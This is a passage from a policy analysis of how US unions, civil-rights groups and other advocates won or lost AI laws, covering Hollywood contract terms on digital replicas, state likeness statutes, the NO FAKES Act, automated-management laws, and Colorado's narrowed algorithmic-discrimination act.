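Actors and screenwriters had unions long before AI threatened their work. SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, broadcasters and recording artists, has about 160,000 dues-paying members and its own negotiators, lawyers and lobbyists. It and the screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America, bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents studios and streaming services. If talks fail, union members can strike. Bereaved parents and fraud victims had no such leverage over the companies they blamed. Performers could get terms from their employers first and then ask legislators to extend those terms to other people.

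### What the 2023 strikes won

Writers stopped work in May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days, according to DLA Piper (2023), a law firm that summarized their settlement. Actors walked out in July and returned after 118 days. Written By, the Writers Guild's magazine, describes AI as one factor in the writers' strike. Both unions also wanted a larger share of streaming revenue, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, valued its members' gains in pay and benefit funding at more than $1 billion. Because the unions won AI terms as part of a larger fight, the strikes don't show that members would have given up months of pay for those terms alone.

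The actors' contract distinguishes two kinds of digital replica. The first is made with the performer's participation, usually by scanning her on set. The producer must give her 48 hours' notice, describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and get her consent. If the producer then uses the replica in the same production, it must pay her for the days she would have worked in person, which removes much of the reason to replace her with a replica.

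The second kind is made from existing footage or recordings, without any new work by the performer. It also requires consent, but the contract sets no minimum price, so a star can demand a high fee while an unknown actor may get very little. Neither rule prevents parody, biography or other uses that the First Amendment protects.

Some of the most heated arguments were about extras. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator said in July 2023 that the studios wanted to scan extras, pay them for one day and keep using the scans forever. The studios denied this. The final contract requires studios to get an extra's consent for a digital replica and bars them from counting replicas toward the minimum number of extras they must hire. Consent protects extras less than stars, because a person who needs the job may not feel able to refuse.

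A studio could generate a poor first draft with AI and hire a writer only to revise it, which pays less and can leave the writer without a credit. Under the 2023 agreement, AI output does not count as literary material, so it cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit in this way. Companies must tell writers when material they are given came from AI, and cannot require writers to use AI software.

Unions can enforce these agreements, mainly through arbitration, but the agreements are not binding law in the sense used here. They cover only the companies that signed them, so they do not apply to a stranger who clones an actor's voice and posts the result online.

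### What later contracts changed

The consent rules soon spread to other kinds of work. Advertisers accepted them in the 2025 commercials contracts, which DLA Piper (2025) called the first major agreement that SAG-AFTRA had negotiated without a strike since 2022. The contracts also let a producer get consent in advance for commercials that a performer has not yet been hired to make, as long as the commercials are described in reasonably specific terms. Video game companies agreed to consent and disclosure rules in mid-2025, after performers had been on strike for almost eleven months, mainly over AI. The performers also won the right to suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company could not keep producing new material with their replicas.

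By 2026 the actors were more worried about synthetic performers, characters that software generates without copying any particular person. The best known is Tilly Norwood. The 2023 contract had required little more than notice to the union and a chance to bargain. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers have now stated that they do not intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless doing so adds "significant additional value" to the production.

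The remedy strengthens this promise, which sounds loose because a producer could argue that almost any saving or special effect adds value. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned, according to the contract summary quoted in The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*. If damages stopped at the actor's normal fee, a studio that broke the rule would at worst pay what it would have paid anyway.

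The actors got these terms without a strike, and Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, wrote that a walkout had never seemed likely. More than 90% of voters approved the contract, but only about 19% of eligible members voted. The studios got a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the employers wanted the extra year for stability and had to make it worthwhile to members. The memory of the 2023 strike probably helped too, but its effect can't be separated from that of the longer contract.

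The writers' gains in 2026 were smaller. Their new agreement keeps the 2023 protections and also requires a company to notify the Writers Guild of America in writing when it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask for a discussion, but it cannot veto the license, and the notice rule does not entitle writers to a share of the fee.

### Likeness laws in Tennessee, California and New York

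Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added the voice to a 1984 law that already protected a person's name and likeness. Governor Bill Lee proposed it, record companies and performers' groups campaigned for it, and both chambers passed it unanimously. The Act protects everyone, famous or not, and extends liability to companies whose tools have the primary purpose of making unauthorized replicas. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) notes that one section protects record labels that have contracts with artists. Without it, the labels would have had to rely on each artist to sue.

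The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, had raised concerns about films that portray real people. The final text largely addresses those concerns by exempting such portrayals, along with news, criticism and satire, as far as the First Amendment protects them.

California passed two narrower laws later that year, both sponsored by SAG-AFTRA. AB 2602, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, covers contract clauses that let a company use a replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The standard closely follows the 2023 contract, so the major studios had already accepted most of it. The law mainly helps people outside the union, such as a newcomer who signs a standard form. It sets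 no fine, and it doesn't protect a performer who had a lawyer from a vague clause.

AB 1836, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who wants to use a replica of a dead performer in a film, recording or similar work to get the estate's consent first. The estate can sue for its actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater. The law exempts parody, documentaries and historical or biographical portrayals, which removed much of the risk for filmmakers.

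New York shows more clearly how concessions to the studios made these laws possible. In 2018 Disney, NBCUniversal and the studios' association opposed a bill that would have given people broad control over digital replicas. The law passed in 2020 covered replicas of dead performers in scripted works but let producers avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer. In 2024 New York adopted a contract rule much like AB 2602. It added two more laws in December 2025, again with SAG-AFTRA's support. One requires heirs' consent for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. The other requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. Advertisements for films, television programs and games are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work they promote.

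### The NO FAKES Act

Performers also want a federal law, because a replica posted in one state is immediately available in the others. Senators Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) lead the campaign for the NO FAKES Act, which would give every American a property right in their voice and visual likeness. People who distribute an unauthorized replica and platforms that knowingly host one would be liable. A platform that made no good-faith effort to remove replicas could face penalties of up to $750,000 per replica.

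The May 2026 version was the bill's fourth appearance in about three years. SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026), and the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, endorsed it. Many companies that might have been expected to oppose the bill also endorsed it. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists Disney, the three largest record companies, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI among the endorsers.

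These companies have good reasons to support it. Record labels and studios could license the new right and use it against outsiders who copy their stars. A company offering a general-purpose AI tool would not be liable merely because someone misused it, since the bill covers only products designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas. The bill would also preempt future state laws on the subject, so platforms would face fewer conflicting rules. The sponsors had won over the film studios earlier. A lawyer for the Motion Picture Association warned senators in April 2024 that the draft threatened legitimate filmmaking, but the association endorsed a revised bill that July.

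The sponsors also tried to satisfy free-speech groups by adding an appeal process, since earlier versions gave people no way to contest a removal. Few people are likely to go through the process for a joke video, because it is demanding. According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the person who posted the material must submit a notarized statement under penalty of perjury and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. A knowingly false statement could cost at least $25,000. If the platform chooses to restore the material, it must wait at least 14 days, and it must remove the material again if the complainant sues.

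The bill still faced opposition after the concession. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, called the appeal process unworkable and predicted that platforms would remove lawful material. Trendacosta (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

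The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18 by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. At least four senators expressed concerns about the bill, including Ted Cruz, the author of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, although S&P Global (2026) described the result as unanimous. On September 30 Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he worried about satire and the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares.

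His objection does not necessarily conflict with his own Act, which gives people no appeal against a removal but covers only intimate images. NO FAKES would cover any realistic replica of a person, including a politician. The White House offered to combine the bill with preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*), but that had not produced a deal either. No later vote has been reported, and the bill, like KOSA, will lapse if this Congress adjourns without passing it.

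### Why training data went to the courts

Creators have had much less success with their other main demand, consent and payment when companies use their work to train AI. California requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and senators have proposed letting copyright owners demand more detailed records. But no American statute requires AI companies to license creators' work before training on it. When the music publishers' association endorsed NO FAKES, its president said that creators still needed protection against unlicensed training.

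States could do little about AI training on copyrighted work. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, so a state law requiring a license for training would invite a strong legal challenge. Tennessee and California could strengthen the right to control one's likeness because that right comes from state law. Creators who wanted a statute on training had to go to Congress, and in September 2026 Cruz said his deepfake law was the only major AI bill the current Congress had enacted.

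A training rule would also cost AI companies far more than a replica rule. Blocking replicas of a few thousand well-known people is manageable for a large developer, but finding and paying the owners of millions of books, images and recordings might change the economics of the whole business. OpenAI supports NO FAKES, yet in March 2025 it urged the federal government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted material.

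Copyright owners, however, could already sue without waiting for Congress. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement without proof of the exact loss, if the owner registered the copyright in time. Class actions also reduce the free-rider problem that Olson described. Lawyers advance the costs and recover them from any settlement, so an author can benefit without organizing anyone.

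The largest early result came from a suit by book authors against Anthropic. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on their books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement compensated authors for piracy but did not give them a right to refuse training. A company that buys the books it trains on can rely on the fair use ruling unless a higher court disagrees.

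Screenwriters were in a weaker position because studios usually own the copyright in their scripts. The Guild therefore had to ask the studios to sue, and Written By reports that it urged them to "come off the sidelines." Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and other studio lawsuits followed. But the studios can settle by selling licenses, in which case writers would get only the notice that their 2026 contract requires.

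### Automated management

Most American workers cannot bargain over AI as actors do, because only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union. So labor federations have sought laws on automated management, meaning the use of software to monitor, score, discipline or dismiss workers. The AFL-CIO's state federations have a task force on AI, led by the presidents of the California and Massachusetts federations. The No Robot Bosses Act, a federal bill proposed in 2023, did not become law.

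The results in 2025 were poor. Steptoe's *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists seven enacted measures under the workplace heading, none of which limits how a private employer manages its staff. They cover subjects such as police reports, training for state employees and New York agencies' use of automated hiring tools, and one is only a resolution asking Congress to act.

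California's SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act," was the main attempt to go further that year. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote it, and the California Labor Federation, the state's main union body, sponsored it. The bill would have required employers to notify workers in writing 30 days before using an automated system for decisions about their jobs, and barred employers from relying on such a system alone to discipline or fire anyone. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He accepted that such systems could harm workers but objected that the restrictions were too broad and that even businesses using innocuous tools would have to send notices.

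McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026. An employer that relies primarily on AI to discipline or fire someone must have a person confirm the decision using other evidence, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The employer must also give the worker a written notice, a description of the data used and the name of someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). These duties apply to individual decisions, so an employer does not have to send notices merely for using scheduling or rating software.

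Newsom also signed several other labor bills that month. The table is based on a press release from the Labor Federation, formally the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

| Law | Union sponsor | Main rule | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Labor Federation and Teamsters | Human review and other evidence before AI-led discipline or firing | Employers |
| SB 951 | Labor Federation | More information for workers about layoffs caused by AI | Employers covered by the state's layoff-notice law |
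| AB 1331 | Labor Federation and Teamsters | No AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Employers |
| AB 1883 | Labor Federation and Teamsters | No AI that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their brains or nerves | Employers |
| AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | A licensed professional, not AI, makes clinical decisions | Health-care providers |
| SB 928 | California Faculty Association | No replacing faculty with AI | California State University |
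| AB 2148 | California Federation of Teachers | School employees and contractors must be people | Public schools |
| AB 1609 | Communications Workers of America | A human representative within 15 minutes of a customer's request | Businesses |

The laws vary a good deal in how much they restrict employers. AB 1331 bans AI cameras in workplace bathrooms, which few employers will object to, and an earlier version also covered break rooms and other off-duty areas. Two of the strictest rules reserve jobs for humans, and they apply to public schools and a public university, where the state already decides who may teach. Illinois had already taken the same approach in 2025, when it barred community colleges from using AI in place of a course's main instructor. None of these laws stops a private company from replacing its staff with AI, although SB 951 requires it to tell workers more when it does.

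Even so, this was a large change from the year before. Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labor leaders had made a priority, according to Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. He vetoed the other two, both meant to protect health-care workers. In an interview for Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the package a breakthrough but said much more remained to be done.

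### Why likeness was easier than workplace control

Celebrities probably brought likeness bills to legislators' attention sooner, but they do not explain which ones passed. An AI-generated song that imitated Drake and the Weeknd attracted hundreds of thousands of listens in 2023, and the singer FKA twigs testified to the Senate about replicas the next year. A warehouse worker's dismissal rarely gets such attention. But NO FAKES, the bill with the most famous supporters, still has not passed, while AB 2602, which mainly protects little-known performers, has. Automated management also has victims who can describe how it affected them. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that, because of her hoarse voice, she struggled with software that scored her empathy.

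The breadth of a bill explains more. Newsom rejected SB 7 partly because it covered so many ordinary tools, and a year later he signed a narrower bill from the same author with the same main sponsor. NO FAKES, which covers many kinds of online speech, ran into trouble that the narrower California and New York laws avoided. Tennessee is the exception. Its law protects everyone and applies to toolmakers, but no legislator voted against it. The state has a large music industry and no major AI developer, so a broad duty there fell mostly on companies based elsewhere.

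This suggests that breadth matters mainly because it increases the number of local businesses that have to pay. The likeness laws cost employers little. Studios had already accepted the main consent rule by contract and obtained exemptions for much of what they wanted to film, while record labels stood to gain from suing imitators. Some of the performers' own employers therefore sided with them against outsiders. With a rule on automated management, the employers who benefit from the software are the ones who must comply, so the cost can't fall on outsiders. The same explanation fits training data. The people whose work is used include famous authors and musicians, but a licensing duty would be very expensive for AI companies, and it has not passed.

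Cost does not fully explain labor's success in 2026, since SB 947 still applies to employers throughout California. Unions had also gained new leverage over Newsom, who is expected to run for president. In February, labor leaders said that his decisions on their AI bills would affect whether they supported him. He narrowed his differences with them on the last day for signing bills in his final scheduled session. The narrower text and the coming campaign both favored a signature, so comparing it with the 2025 veto cannot show which mattered more. Even with this leverage, unions could not get everything they asked for, as the two health-care vetoes show.

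## Why did civil-rights groups lose ground on algorithmic discrimination?

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organizations, published principles on automated decisions in 2014. Several experienced legal organizations also took up the subject: the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, formed in 1963 at President Kennedy's request; the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, whose lawyers won *Brown v. Board of Education*; and the ACLU, with affiliates across the country. A newer group, the Algorithmic Justice League, works only on AI. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016 after finding that face-detection software detected her face only when she wore a white mask.

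Civil-rights groups had good evidence. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The next year Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program used to choose patients for extra medical care. It treated past spending as a measure of need, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how sick they were. Correcting the error would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from about 18% to 47%. In 2020 the Legal Defense Fund and a student-borrower group challenged the lender Upstart, whose lending model factored in where applicants had gone to college. In one test, a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more for a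 loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart agreed to let outside experts examine the model.

This evidence compares groups or imaginary applicants, so it can show that a program is biased but seldom identifies a person who lost something because of the bias.

### Why a biased model has no obvious victims

Suppose hiring software screens 1,000 white and 200 Black applicants who are equally qualified on average, and passes 50% of the white applicants but 30% of the Black applicants. At the 50% rate, 100 Black applicants would have passed instead of 60, so 40 people miss out on an interview because of the bias.

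The software rejects 140 Black applicants, and it would have rejected 100 of them even without the bias. If the bias never helps a Black applicant, the chance that it caused any given rejection is 40 in 140, or about 29%. A court that asked whether bias had more likely than not kept a particular applicant from getting an interview would have to answer no in all 140 cases, even though bias harmed 40 of the applicants.

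Disparate-impact law partly solves this problem by letting people rely on a group's results. Federal guidelines have long treated a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign, and here the Black applicants' rate is three-fifths. But applicants don't know the pass rates, and a small employer may not learn much from its own. If ten of the Black applicants apply to one company, about three will pass. A fair model with a 50% pass rate would pass three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time, so the result could easily be chance. Chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap across all 200 applicants, but usually only the vendor or a very large employer has that much data.

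Some people have come forward anyway. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued the company in 2023, and in May 2025 a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating. In March 2025 the ACLU and its partners filed a complaint in Colorado on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who was turned down for a promotion at the software company Intuit after an automated video interview. The interview company, HireVue, replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment. By contrast, parents who sued chatbot companies could quote what the chatbot had written to their child.

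A law can avoid this problem by requiring companies that sell or use the software to check it for bias themselves. Colorado passed such a law in 2024.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored the bill. He and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had prepared identical bills that they hoped other states would copy. As Colorado's final votes approached, Connecticut's governor said he would veto Maroney's. Rodriguez went ahead alone, and his bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) in The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

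The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as enacted, covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required the companies that build such systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, including unlawful disparities that nobody had intended. The Colorado Sun (2024) described the coverage of unintended disparities as the difference from existing laws against intentional discrimination.

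Deployers also had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, and check every year that the system was not discriminating. If a developer learned that its system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers. In the hiring example, the employer would in practice have had to look for the gap between 50% and 30%, and the 40 applicants could have benefited without learning they had been at risk.

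The bill lacked a strong campaign. Lobbyists in Colorado must register their clients' positions, and FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists only Consumer Reports in support. The ACLU of Colorado wanted amendments. The state AFL-CIO, a teachers' union and a Teamsters local all registered as opponents at first, but were no longer registered as opponents by the final vote. Groups can support a bill without a registered lobbyist, so the list probably understates its backing. Still, the law seems to have owed more to Rodriguez, acting as a policy entrepreneur, than to pressure from the people it would protect.

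The same list shows that the bill affected many kinds of business. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce sought amendments, as did hospitals, banks, insurers, mortgage lenders, real estate agents, Uber, Instacart and two airlines. Several chambers of commerce opposed the bill outright.

### Two years of delay and a lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who made his fortune in technology, signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations." The Consumer Technology Association had urged him to reject it (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). Almost immediately, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised in a joint letter to revise the law (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

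Talks on a revision failed in the spring of 2025. Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats, including US Senator Michael Bennet, then pressed for a delay (Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*). In a special session that August, legislators again failed to agree on changes and moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Weiser's office, which would have enforced the law, had complained in 2024 that the bill had too few guardrails.

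Polis next convened a working group that met largely in private. Its members came from consumer groups, unions, hospitals, school districts, technology companies and other businesses. On March 17, 2026, they unanimously proposed replacing the law, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of Colorado's AI legislation.

In April, Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 act, arguing that it violated the First Amendment and equal protection. On April 24 the federal government moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). The Justice Department argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The act did exempt the use of AI solely to widen an applicant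 pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and on April 27 a federal court issued an order suspending it. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls this a temporary restraining order. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the court did not rule on the merits because legislators were likely to replace the act. The order therefore left open whether a state may require companies to prevent disparate impact.

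Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 189, a few days later. It passed in under two weeks, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on May 14. Rodriguez called his original law "pretty aggressive" and said he might have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

### What the new law keeps

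The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could still delay it. The Federal Trade Commission has suggested that federal law may override even this version. The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
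|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A duty of reasonable care to prevent it, even if unintended | No new duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Testing | Risk program, impact assessments and yearly reviews | None |
| Notice before a decision | A statement about the system and its purpose | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons, including how the system contributed | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role |
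| Correction and appeal | A right to correct personal data and to appeal | A right to correct facts, but not scores or predictions; human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; companies usually have 60 days to fix a violation, a rule that expires in 2030 |

Some of the remaining protections are useful. The person who reviews a decision must have the authority to overturn it and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. Using software is no defense to a discrimination claim. An employer or a vendor cannot use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. The new law also covers older scoring programs that might not have counted as AI under the 2024 act.

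But the testing requirements, the best way to find statistical victims, are gone. Each of the 140 rejected applicants in the example would receive a letter describing the software's role, but the letter would not have to mention that Black applicants passed at 30% and white applicants at 50%. A human reviewer might overturn a bad decision, but would normally see one file at a time, which would not reveal the difference in pass rates.

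The law also has large exemptions. Hospitals, clinics and health plans are exempt from most of the duties except when they act as employers, and a lender that already sends the notices required by federal credit law may not have to send another. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to enforce the law in its first budget year, assuming the department would need 40% of one full-time employee. The law takes effect halfway through that year.

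### Support from some advocates, amendments from others

Nobody testified against SB 189 at its Senate hearing on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative among the bill's supporters. Consumer Reports, the worker-rights group Towards Justice, the Data & Society Research Institute and a local of the Communications Workers of America asked for amendments.

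Data & Society wanted annual audits with published results, and the communications workers wanted to remove the 60-day grace period. Jed Brown, a computer scientist, asked for a private right of action because he expected more violations than the attorney general could handle. Businesses had fought hard to keep such a right out, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026).

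Supporters did not consider the bill ideal either. Adam Fox of the Consumer Health Initiative, who had served on the working group, told senators that all sides had made concessions and that changes could upset the balance. After the vote, a coalition of labor and consumer groups called the law "a good first step," although the AFL-CIO had said at the hearing that the bill gave workers less protection than the 2024 act. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it but complained that it did nowhere near enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was more openly critical in its statement *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), listing the lost safeguards and objecting that individuals still could not sue under the law.

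The advocates' choice is understandable, because they had no assurance that the 2024 act would take effect. Its enforcer had agreed not to enforce it, and the governor wanted to replace it. By May, the advocates could realistically hope for requirements on notice and human review, but probably not on testing.

### Was the 2024 act unworkable?

Polis had warned in 2024 of a "complex compliance regime," and parts of the act support that description. Any AI-generated recommendation that served as a basis for a decision counted as a substantial factor, so the rules applied to a school district trying out a program as well as to a large bank. A company that used software it had not built had to guard against foreseeable bias in it, but the act set no numerical threshold for an unacceptable disparity. Critics also expected the right of appeal to flood organizations with complaints. Business leaders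 blamed the act when the software company Palantir moved its headquarters out of Colorado, although Palantir may have had other reasons.

Defenders of the act can reply that it required only reasonable care, and that a company that followed the rules was presumed to have taken it. A company could cover several similar systems in one assessment or reuse one it had done under another law. Many organizations with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the heaviest duties. Because the act never took effect, nobody knows what compliance would have cost.

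The critics' objections to the act's breadth are more convincing than their objections to testing. Legislators could have exempted more small organizations and minor uses and still required large employers and vendors to test, but they removed the testing requirement for everyone.

### What survives elsewhere

Colorado was the main example of the collapse Brennen saw in 2026. Virginia's governor had already vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, calling it too burdensome, and Texas had settled for a law that requires proof of intent to discriminate.

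Narrower rules survive, mostly in employment. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the tools' results by race and sex every year, and to publish a summary. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. Connecticut's 2026 law bars employers from citing an automated system as a defense to a discrimination claim, and courts there may give employers credit for having tested the system for bias.

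Legislators also protected some of the same people without mentioning discrimination. Brennen counted at least six new state laws in the first half of 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI, including one in Republican Iowa and one in Democratic Washington. Such a law may help a patient who is wrongly denied coverage whether or not the software was biased, but it covers only one industry.

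### Wrongful arrests and facial recognition

The same civil-rights groups could name victims in their campaign against police use of facial recognition. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched blurry security footage to an old driver's license photo of him. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail. All four are Black.

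Williams could find out what had happened to him, which a rejected job applicant usually cannot do. A police file linked the footage, the match and the arrest, and he could show he was not the thief. He sued Detroit with the ACLU's help and settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because a witness picked that person from a photo lineup held directly after one. They must also review past cases in which they used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Having a named victim clearly mattered here, because the rules address the mistakes police made in his case.

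It is harder to show that Williams and the others influenced legislation. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Washington State regulated the technology in March 2020, both before the public first heard of Williams in June 2020. Vermont, Massachusetts, Virginia and Maine adopted limits over roughly the next year, but many legislatures were then reconsidering police powers after the murder of George Floyd, so the effect of the wrongful arrests cannot be isolated. Virginia loosened its restrictions in 2022. Williams testified before a House subcommittee in July 2021, but Congress still has not limited police use of the technology.

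Colorado passed a facial recognition law in 2022, two years before the AI act, and has not repealed it. But in 2026, three bills to restrict police access to other identifying data, such as license-plate reader records, failed in the legislature, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

The groups did better on facial recognition than on automated decisions. By the end of 2024, about 15 states had limited police use of the technology. One possible reason is that facial recognition had named victims. Another is that these laws mainly restrict police departments, whereas a general law on automated decisions would have restricted employers, landlords and lenders throughout the state.

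### Weighing the explanations

CAID concludes from Colorado's record that AI bills tend to succeed when they address well-defined harms with identifiable victims, build on existing law, win support from both parties and avoid provoking opposition from an industry. But these features often occur together. Colorado's laws on sexual deepfakes have all of them and the 2024 act had almost none, so comparing the two cannot show which features mattered.

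Federal hostility came too late to explain why the retreat began. In 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to revise the act. SB 189 was almost identical to the working group's draft except for a tighter grace period, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The group published that draft before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain most of the new law's content. The Trump administration's December 2025 order against state AI laws came before the draft and probably weakened the advocates' position. Rodriguez cited both federal policy and the technology companies' spending in explaining why he accepted less.

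As with fraud, existing law also made it easier for legislators to do without new duties. The Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act already protected job applicants, and SB 189 expressly preserves it, so legislators could cut the 2024 act without appearing to permit discrimination. The older law is a poor substitute for testing because someone must suspect discrimination before bringing a claim. Federal enforcement has also weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

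Civil-rights groups probably lost ground mainly because so many businesses were affected. A duty on everyone who uses automated decisions gave hospitals, banks, airlines and school districts a reason to side with software companies, and these organizations had influence with Democrats who might have resisted the technology industry alone. The lack of visible victims also hurt civil-rights groups, because few applicants or tenants could tell legislators that the act would have helped them.

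Colorado's insurance law suggests, however, that a strong law can pass even when victims are hard to identify. In 2021 the state prohibited insurers from using outside data and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate, and required them to check for such discrimination. People harmed by insurers' models are as hard to identify as those harmed by hiring software, but the law covers only one industry, which already had its own regulator. SB 189 left the insurers' duties in place.

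## Who campaigned for catastrophic-risk laws, and how did these pass without organized victims?

Encode, one of the sponsors of California's frontier safety law, began by campaigning against a present harm. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerized risk scores. Its first volunteers were mostly high school and college students. It later took up catastrophic risk while continuing its other work. In 2025 it organized five open letters against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, on behalf of more than 150 organizations and 850 parents, according to Encode AI (2025).

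The law had two other sponsors. Economic Security California Action belongs to a national group that promotes guaranteed income and opposes concentrated corporate power. It particularly wanted CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers who cannot afford the hardware that AI companies use. Its director, Teri Olle, gave more space to CalCompute than to safety in the organization's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). The Secure AI Project is a small policy organization that works on laws for frontier developers.

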